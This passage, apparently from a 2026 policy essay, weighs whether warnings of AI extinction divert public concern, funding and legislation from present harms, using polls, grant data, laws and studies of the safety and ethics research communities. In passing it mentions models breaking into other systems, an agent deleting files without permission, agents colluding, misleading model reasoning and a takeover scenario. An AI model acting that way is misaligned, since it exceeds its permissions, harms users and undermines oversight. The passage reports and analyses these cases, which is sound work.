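Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share expecting more good was 34% both times. If talk of extinction made people worry less about nearer harms, the share expecting more harm would probably have fallen more clearly.

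This is the best comparison available, but it is weak. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three.

It is harder still to judge what would have happened without the warnings, because concern about AI was already growing quickly. In Quinnipiac University's (2026) trend figures, the share expecting more harm in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, roughly a point a month. At that rate it would have reached about 61% by the end of September. A critic could therefore argue that the warnings left public concern about present harms eight points lower than it would otherwise have been. An equally good explanation is that most of the people who could easily be persuaded already had been. A straight-line projection from two polls is not enough to show which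 explanation is right.

Other events coincided with the warnings. Between March and September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems, AI kept improving, and candidates in the midterm elections argued about data centres. Any of these could have changed, for better or worse, what people expected from AI in their daily lives.

There is also no earlier figure to compare with the 73% who were concerned about human survival in September. The March poll found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned, but it asked about AI in general, so the two figures don't show that concern fell during an exceptionally alarming month for AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, fits the more natural guess that alarm rose. Without a baseline, though, nobody can tell how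 much fear of extinction rose, and so how strong the supposed treatment was.

The public became worried about jobs while still hearing warnings of extinction, and this worry was already high before anybody at Anthropic resigned. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had worsened this year after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

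A survey that happened to be collecting responses on 8 September could provide better evidence by comparing people who answered just before Coxon's posts with those who answered just after. This would exclude the effects of most other events that summer, but it would capture only the first few days of a reaction that lasted for weeks.

### Which warnings move people

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that it is the wrong thing to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and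 least compelling of four messages in each.

Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. The messages about children were the most consistent: it made little difference which of the three messages people saw. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18–24, where it came fourth.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public over AI. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they were not trying to belittle the risk of extinction, and the result must have been somewhat unwelcome. But organisations that design campaigns have an interest in finding that the message needs to change.

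The ranking doesn't separate present harms from future ones as neatly as the paper's title suggests. Weapons of mass destruction ranked moderately high, ahead of inequality and mental health, both of which AI is already affecting. Much of the fear about jobs is also about the future. The successful messages all seem to describe harms that people can picture happening to someone they know.

Each theme was also represented by only three messages. Mental health scored low largely because of one message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score by as much.

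The method only ranks messages, so one that beats 17 others might still persuade nobody to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also have some less artificial evidence about behaviour, from internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. In that case a present harm led people to look up AI regulation, which years of warnings about extinction apparently had not done.

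Their paper predates Coxon's posts. After the response to those posts, it is no longer plausible that the public cannot engage with the subject of extinction, though people may still not do anything about it.

They recommend using concern about present harms to reduce catastrophic risks. Campaigners would talk about jobs and children so that voters demand regulation of AI, which would also reduce the catastrophic risks. This could work for a measure that serves both purposes, such as independent safety testing. But it could fail if a government responds to fear about jobs by paying for retraining, which would give those voters what they asked for without reducing the risk of extinction.

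### From worry to action

Worry about AI, whether about extinction or present harms, seems to have surprisingly little effect on voters' priorities. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters expected extinction and still left AI out of their top two.

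That leaves about 2% of voters who did both. Roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely put AI among their top issues, compared with about one in 18 of everybody else. With rounded figures this small, the difference means almost nothing. Before September, at least, voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

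One explanation is that people who tell pollsters extinction is likely don't believe it firmly enough to act on it, since their answer commits them to nothing. Another is that they see no use in acting. In May, 67% of Americans told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly would not make sure AI is used appropriately. In September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. A voter who fears extinction but expects both parties to handle it equally badly has no reason to base a vote on it.

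Fear about jobs faces a similar difficulty. People in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe cared a great deal about work, but rarely thought of it as a political matter. They often felt responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. Many people also expect AI to harm other people's jobs rather than their own. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about losing theirs.

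Hoes and Gilardi measured whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article gives no results for this. Those results would help show whether warnings lead to action, since a warning that leaves concern about bias unchanged could still make people more or less willing to sign a petition.

Some people do act on a fear of extinction. More than 134,000 have signed the Future of Life Institute's demand for a ban on superintelligence. But signing takes only a minute, and that number is small compared with 27% of America's registered voters, which is over 40 million people.

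Data centres have prompted more political activity than fears of extinction or job loss, judging by how often they now come up in election campaigns. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their own community. Of those opponents, 72% cited the cost of electricity and 64% cited water use. Unlike the threat of extinction or job loss, a data centre has a specific location and usually needs a local official's approval, so residents know whom to complain to and can tell whether they have won.

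## Do future risks take money and lawmakers' attention from present harms?

Warnings of extinction can cause a campaign against deepfakes to lose its grant or its place on a committee's agenda, even if the public remains as worried about deepfakes as before. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, complained that people kept asserting or denying such effects without looking for them. He examined new policies, internet searches, critics' followers on social media, grants and the history of environmentalism, and found little sign that talk of extinction had taken attention or money from present harms.

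The AI policies of 2023 mostly dealt with both present and future harms, as President Biden's order on AI did. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The exception was Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk related to existential risk. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence for the critics, but thought an international meeting had good reason to concentrate on global dangers.

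He used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number usually varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Critics such as Emily Bender also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the warnings as before them.

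Their organisations did not seem to find it harder to raise money either. A 2021 Ford Foundation grant gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year. The foundation's next grant, in August 2023, gave it about $443,000 a year.

People who reject the distraction argument often say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from older environmental problems. Grunewald distrusted this comparison because very few environmentalists care about present damage but doubt future damage, so hardly anyone would complain about a distraction. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and climate change could have drawn attention away from it without causing a public dispute.

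He also doubted his search estimates, which assume that no hidden cause affected interest in several subjects at once. That is unlikely, because one chatbot behaving strangely can lead people to search for all of them. He added that grantmakers may take more than a few months to change their priorities. He came to think the whole question mattered less than the size of the risks, because people who agreed on that would have little left to argue about. He disclosed that he was closer to AI safety than to its critics.

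Searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply only in August 2025, after a teenager's suicide, so the warnings of 2023 had not used up the public's interest in present harms. Nobody seems to have repeated the count of followers, and a new count would be less informative now that many academics have left the site.

A newer environmental comparison is more useful than the old one. Fortune (2026) notes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI in May 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue, so there was no public backlash to help his message spread. Opposition to them still barely existed when two leading safety researchers left OpenAI a year later. Coxon resigned after that opposition had grown, and far more people noticed. Four resignations are too few to prove that one worry increased the other, especially since AI improved so much in between. But they fit poorly with the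 idea that worries about data centres and extinction compete for the same attention.

### Where the money comes from

Money for AI safety has grown greatly since Grunewald wrote. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders with their past and expected giving.

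On the other side, the MacArthur Foundation and nine other American foundations have formed Humanity AI, which promises $500 million over five years to give people a say in how AI develops. *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) describes the European AI & Society Fund's smaller grants to European campaigners, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a smaller fund for American community groups. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gives more than either fund, but the projects in Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) are mostly useful applications, such as farming advice, rather than work on harms.

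All of these sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI itself. Five technology companies may spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure this year, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| All 13 AI safety funders on Manifund's list | About $570m | About $1.85bn expected |
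| Humanity AI | – | About $100m, if it spends evenly |
| McGovern Foundation, AI for public purposes | Over $75m | – |
| OpenAI Foundation, community groups | $40.5m | $9.5m, and $50m more committed |
| European AI & Society Fund | €2.4m | – |
| Five technology companies, infrastructure | – | Up to $828bn |

The totals for the 13 funders are rough. They include some money twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another. They also include $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published a list of such grants. Many of Coefficient's commitments cover several years. Even so, AI safety funders probably expect to give more than ten times as much this year as Humanity AI. The five companies may spend about $450 on infrastructure for every dollar the safety funders give.

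The gap is just as clear in individual grants. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded, among Humanity AI's first awards. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is 320 times as much as either award. The European AI & Society Fund received a record 325 proposals for its €2.4 million, enough for about €7,400 per proposal if divided equally.

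Marcus guessed in September that people who warn of doom had raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars". If he meant all the money for AI safety, he was too cautious. Coefficient's commitments for 2024, 2025 and August 2026 come to $871 million, and the other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157 million in 2025. Together these exceed a billion dollars, without counting earlier years or the rest of 2026. The technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimated in 2025 that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, Fortune (2025) reported.

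It is much less clear that warnings attracted the money. Coefficient Giving attributes its growth to rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, the companies' soaring revenue and the large new donations it expects from others. Its main donors plainly share the fears behind the warnings, but they were worried about AI long before Coxon resigned, so they didn't need news coverage to persuade them. Some of the money also goes to work other than warnings, such as the $68 million Coefficient recommended for Epoch AI, which measures AI's progress and publishes the results.

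Spending by governments and companies is harder to compare. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, have put more than £27 million into a fund for alignment research. The chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. No similar total exists for present harms, because much of the public money spent on them goes through regulators, police forces and courts that don't report their AI spending separately. A company that removes bias from a product probably records the cost as ordinary engineering.

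### Do the two kinds of work share donors?

If one foundation funds both AI safety and research on bias, a larger grant for one may mean a smaller grant for the other. Even a billion dollars for AI safety may not reduce funding for research on bias if the two have different donors.

AI safety and work on present harms have different main donors. None of Humanity AI's ten founding foundations, which include Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, appears among Manifund's AI safety funders. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped worrying about extinction, they would probably not give the money to critics of facial recognition. Coefficient's other large causes include global health and farm animals, so AI safety is more likely to take money from malaria nets than from fairness research. However, Coefficient says it is increasing its spending on global health too.

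A few donors pay for both. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, before it had made any grants that Manifund counts as AI safety. It expects to give more to safety in 2026, but has also promised the community fund another $50 million. The community groups do not necessarily study or oppose AI's harms, and some of the money will help them use AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $63 million in grants this year, including about $8 million through its Fairness Track. The track's name suggests that donors who fear extinction are willing to consider other arguments, but the money may not have gone to work on bias, since most of the fund's grants are meant to reduce existential risk.

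Research on future risks and research on present harms can compete for people even if their donors are separate. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries, and says that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. DAIR can't match those salaries out of a $500,000 grant. A young researcher who cares about both subjects may therefore choose AI safety, even though no foundation has moved money from one to the other. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have made that choice, and such a count would be better evidence than any comparison of budgets.

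The two communities may soon have to compete for donors as well. The technology site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, about 20 times what the AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Many of these people work on AI and take the risk of human extinction seriously, so critics have reason to worry about where the money will go. Everyone else has reason to worry too, because people whose wealth depends on AI companies would then be paying for much of the independent scrutiny of those companies.

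### What legislators have done since 2023

Some recent measures address present harms, some address severe risks from advanced models, and a few address both. The table covers the main American and European ones.

| Measure | Harm it mainly addresses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Both | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Present | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
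| EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models | Both, with extra duties for the most capable models | The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Present | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act (2025), on sexual images shared without consent | Present | Law |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Future | Took effect in January 2026 |
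| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Present | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Nine states' lawsuits against OpenAI | Present | In court |
| Three frontier AI proposals in Congress | Mostly future | None has passed |

The law still addresses present harms. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and its law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

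Counting laws proves little, though, because a narrow ban is given the same weight as a broad set of protections. The EU's new ban covers apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The postponed duties cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school.

This postponement is one of the critics' best examples, because Europe delayed its main protection against biased decisions but went ahead with enforcing its rules for the most powerful models. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that delayed them, came into force six days earlier. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their turnover.

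But warnings of extinction don't explain the difference well. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk duties were not ready, whereas experts had finished a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. That month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules because they feared falling behind foreign competitors. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules it disliked. Europe delayed rules because of cost and trade, and it delayed the high-risk duties in particular because the standards for them were missing.

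The nudification ban was a response to a scandal at the start of 2026, when people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Lawmakers added the ban to the package that postponed the other duties, so one bill weakened protection against some present harms and strengthened it against others.

### Britain's institute drops bias

In November 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The government said the institute would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

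Critics can fairly say they predicted this. In 2023 Chen described how Vice President Kamala Harris had tried to stretch the word "safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to individuals to threats to humanity. He feared that calling all of these risks "safety" would narrow the remedies people could ask for. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on racism and AI safety, argues that the field counts misuse and alignment failures as safety problems but classes racism as an ethics problem, which people treat as less important. A government that thinks about bias this way can drop the subject from an institute's work without seeming to abandon safety.

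Another possible cause is that Britain wanted good trade relations with the Trump administration, which was hostile to work on bias and associated it with its political opponents. Three days before the announcement, the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. Britain has never given this as its reason for dropping bias, so the explanation is only an inference from the dates.

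Fear of extinction probably did not cause the change, because the government also removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The United States did the same four months later, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. Its focus moved from fairness towards security, and only partly from present harms to future ones.

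The warnings of 2023 did play an earlier part, because without them Britain might never have founded the institute, and security officials would have had less to take over. But then there would also have been no institute with bias in its remit.

### Harms that official agendas leave out

The most careful academic case for the critics concerns which harms officials notice. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks governments discuss. They blame an emphasis on catastrophe in discussions such as Britain's 2023 summit and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles for advanced AI.

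To show what such discussions were missing, they collected 167 papers on the harms and risks of large AI models by searching databases and following references from a core set of papers. They sorted the problems into 14 categories, according to whether each affects individuals, society or the natural world. Many of the papers were about bias, and others covered unreliable answers, propaganda, the treatment of workers and the use of natural resources.

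This is good evidence that officials had plenty of research on present harms to read. It's weaker evidence about what they did with it, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not sort the summit's or the G7's documents the way they sorted the research. The G7's code of conduct mentions chemical weapons and models that copy themselves, but also harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and violations of privacy. Counting the subjects in both sets of documents would have shown how much they differed from the research.

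Their complaint about the British summit is stronger. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement on extinction shortly before the summit opened, so the warnings very probably shaped its agenda. The organisers said they were not playing down bias or lost jobs, which they thought existing international and national bodies could handle better. That would be a good answer if those bodies had then acted, but Britain still has no general law on AI.

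Yet a summit called because of the risk of extinction did not necessarily take time from discrimination, since nobody had planned a summit on that. The emphasis on extinction also did not last through the next large summits, in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, which gave far more attention to jobs, investment and access to AI. If warnings about extinction had been all that kept discrimination off the agenda, governments should have done much more about it once those warnings no longer dominated the meetings.

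Two years on, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares how countries govern AI, finds that the gap remains. Safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of policy, but most of the new policies concern technical matters, such as reliability and resistance to attack, and do too little about surveillance, intimidation and discrimination.

This supports the complaint that governments neglect present harms, but not the usual explanation that future risks distract them. Any bank or ministry would want reliable software and protection against hackers even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Some governments also have a motive for not restricting surveillance. The index records countries whose governments have deployed AI systems that it classes as an unacceptable risk, and those governments are unlikely to be the first to ban such systems.

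### Congress and the states

Recent warnings have had their most visible effect in the United States Congress. The day after Coxon's posts, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm as only slowly reaching Washington. It suggested that researchers may use a 10% chance of doom to express great uncertainty, while everyone else hears it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave such a figure before take-off.

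In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer counted three major proposals as of 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Warnings probably helped prompt lawmakers' interest, along with the attack on Hugging Face and the rapid progress of AI.

It is harder to find a bill on present harms that Congress gave up in exchange for work on future risks. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies check automated decisions for bias, was introduced in 2019 and again in 2022, before the famous open letters, and failed both times. In 2025 Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes. Deepfakes divide the parties less than bias does, and the Act's passage suggests that Congress can act on a present harm when both parties dislike it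 enough.

The new proposals could also help people harmed by AI today. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could cover an agent that breaks into a company's computers. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its rules for chatbots.

The most serious threat to those state laws has come from people who want less regulation of every kind. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have covered rules on discrimination and chatbots as well as catastrophic risk. Its supporters talked about innovation and competition with China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. Fortune reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, said that autumn that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured,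 and cited Weiss-Blatt's research on the donors behind AI safety as evidence. An official who believes that has a reason to ignore complaints about lost jobs as well as warnings of extinction.

Congress could still prove the critics right. To win industry support for a law on advanced models, it could cancel the states' protections against chatbots and biased software. Concern about future AI would then have led to people losing protection they already had.

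## Can the same research serve present and future risks?

AI safety and AI ethics would have less reason to compete for money and staff if the same study could serve both people harmed by AI today and people who fear a catastrophe. Similarly, Congress could not easily trade one kind of protection for the other if a single measure provided both. Some studies could serve both groups, but the researchers who would have to carry them out mostly work separately.

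### How separate the communities are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation between the two fields by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "disparate impact" for ethics, then used a language model to remove papers about other topics. Of the 6,442 papers left, only 9.5% contained both safety and ethics keywords.

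Most authors had written just one of these papers, so Roytburg and Miller concentrated on the 4,564 who had written at least two. Among them, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to community, the figure would have been about half.

The divide is less sharp than this suggests, because 51% of these authors had published on both subjects. A paper shared by a safety researcher and an ethics researcher counts towards both their records, so at least one of them must have published on both. The published percentages are consistent if Roytburg and Miller assigned such people to the side they lean towards, so some of the collaborations "within" a community were probably between people who know both subjects.

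The shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher runs through the best-connected 5% of authors 88.1% of the time. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Networks of researchers tend to depend on their best-connected members, and the divide between safety and ethics adds very little to that dependence.

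Distance within the network is also limited evidence that the two fields are separate, because ethics researchers seem to be scattered in general, not especially cut off from safety researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random, but the share was even lower, at 15.0%, for pairs of ethics researchers.

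The sample has gaps. In a trial, the keyword search missed a fifth of known ethics papers, and the language model could remove papers but not recover missing ones. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, preprints and company reports. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work.

### What both communities study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They included all 1,775 papers published at the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they assembled 1,780 papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing collection. They compared the vocabulary by computer, and then one of them read every title and abstract and sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss. Each paper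 received categories from its own field's list and then from a combined list, so a safety paper could be classified under an ethics problem.

Several concerns appeared in both fields, though the fields approach them differently:

| Shared concern | AI ethics mostly asks | AI safety mostly asks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can explain | Can the people affected understand and challenge a decision? | Can developers understand, monitor and control the model? |
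| Unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce | Do the tests measure fair outcomes? | Do the tests measure robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable when a system causes harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Where did the data come from, and was it legal to use? | What has the model memorised, and how well does it generalise? |

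Other concerns are studied almost entirely in one field or the other. Ethics papers cover software that manages workers, the collection of personal data without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety papers cover AI that improves itself, agents that collude with one another, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Ethics researchers often involve people affected by a system in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

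The choice of papers partly determines these results. A conference with "fairness" in its name will attract papers on fairness, and the sample leaves out work such as a law journal article on AI discrimination. One person assigned all the categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside "sociotechnical safety", a newer field that tries to combine safety and ethics. They found that the wording of safety papers has been moving closer to that of ethics papers, but recognise that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

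They describe four ways in which the communities deal with each other, and had a language model assign 3,536 of the papers to them:

- Radical confrontation, which tries to discredit the other side (32 papers).
- Disengagement, which avoids the other side's concerns (3,373).
- Compartmentalised coexistence, in which both sides share conferences or committees but keep their work separate (72).
- Critical bridging, which looks for shared problems while being open about disagreements (59).

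Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring cannot distinguish refusal from irrelevance. A paper on errors in training data may never mention ethics because ethics is irrelevant to its topic. The share of confrontational papers is more informative. Fewer than 1% of papers attack the other side, so the quarrel evidently takes place mostly in open letters, interviews and social media.

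### Access for outside evaluators

Researchers who study present harms and those who study future risks both need to test AI systems that companies would rather test themselves. As an example of cooperation between the two groups, Bristow and colleagues cite an open letter calling for a "safe harbour" for independent evaluation. A safe harbour protects researchers who test a product in good faith from punishment by the company. It would help someone measuring bias as much as someone testing whether a model can be made to deceive its users.

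The two kinds of evaluator don't always need the same access. An audit like Gender Shades requires only permission to submit many test cases. A search for hidden abilities may require access to the model's inner workings, or to a version without its safeguards. Evaluators with this deeper access, such as those now embedded at Anthropic, could also test for bias with little extra work. Britain's institute saved some staff time when it dropped bias from its work, but it gave up a chance to use its position to study both kinds of risk.

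However, ethics researchers often need more than access to the developer. To find the bias in health-care software, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records. A rule that gives evaluators access to AI companies, but not to the employers, banks and hospitals that use their products, would help safety research much more than ethics research.

### Reports of incidents

A shared record of failures would also help both communities. If an agent deletes a customer's files without permission, the deletion harms the customer now and gives safety researchers an early warning of what a more capable agent might do. Ethics researchers could use the same record to find out who is harmed most often.

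But some harms never produce an incident to report. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether an argument proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, yet over many conversations the user may find it harder to consider any other view. It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot made the user isolated or the user was already isolated before turning to it. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate and mention studies in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions.

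Small biases are invisible in a similar way. Suppose hiring software gives men a 10% chance of an interview and equally qualified women a 9% chance. No rejected woman can tell that the software was responsible, so nobody files a report. Detecting the difference reliably would take the records of about 13,500 men and 13,500 women. Few employers have that many applicants, but a regulator could combine the records of several. A reporting scheme that serves both communities therefore needs to collect ordinary outcomes as well as dramatic failures.

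### Explaining what a model does

Methods for explaining a model's output are the most technical of the three examples, and the two fields already share some of them. One is the autoencoder, a program that learns to translate data into a code from which it can rebuild the original. The code can reveal patterns in the data, and ethics researchers use it to look for bias in how a model represents people. Safety researchers use a variant, the sparse autoencoder, to break down the activity inside a model into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers' tools could also help auditors. An auditor might, for example, discover that a model treats a postcode as a sign of race, even if the developer removed race from the data.

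Safety researchers could learn from ethics researchers to check whether an explanation of an AI system helps anybody. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer scientists built many tools for explaining AI, assuming the tools would help people make better decisions. Later experiments found that explanations could make people trust AI too much and make worse decisions. An engineer who reads a plausible explanation of why a model is safe could also trust it too much.

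The fields still need different kinds of explanation. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change before applying again, which they can't learn from a list of features inside the model. A simple explanation that helps the applicant may leave out what a safety researcher needs to know.

### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a more ambitious case for joint work, arguing that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, as when a superintelligence takes over. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken institutions over time, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

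Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everybody. Then a cyberattack by AI cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts official information, so governments fail to restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

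Suppose, for illustration, that a severe shock comes once a decade, and that each shock has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse if institutions are healthy but a 5% chance if they are weak. Over 50 years, the risk of collapse is about 5% with healthy institutions and 23% with weak ones. Preventing the harms that weaken institutions would then be one of the best ways to reduce existential risk, though it would achieve very little against a superintelligence that even healthy institutions could not stop.

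Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread and disrupted economies. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent, since the world largely recovered from the pandemic. The second is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. She thinks this is a reason to monitor them more closely. That is sensible, but anyone monitoring them would need to know when a society is close to collapse, and she leaves how to set that threshold to future work.

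Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh leaves out most of what people would do in response. In scenarios like hers, each harm makes the others worse, while the public rarely organises to stop any of them. She does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance only leads to more surveillance. Opposition to data centres suggests that Jedlička is right to expect more resistance. He doesn't find that prospect entirely reassuring, because he thinks conflict over AI could itself be a major disruption.

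Jedlička makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes a slow decline that could happen without a final shock. In his summary, people lose influence as AI replaces them at work, in culture and in government, until institutions no longer serve human interests.

Swoboda and colleagues describe an argument that AI is more likely to cause serious harm than to end humanity. The harm would come through human mistakes and the gradual worsening of existing problems. Sceptics who accept this argument see a reason to spend less on superintelligence, whereas Kasirzadeh wants research on both kinds of catastrophe.

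Her argument also offers ethics researchers limited support, because it gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about present harms only if those harms weaken society as a whole, and Kasirzadeh says that not all of them do. A welfare system that wrongly cuts off a few thousand disabled people would probably not cause a civilisation to collapse, but it would still be a serious injustice.

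### What joint work cannot solve

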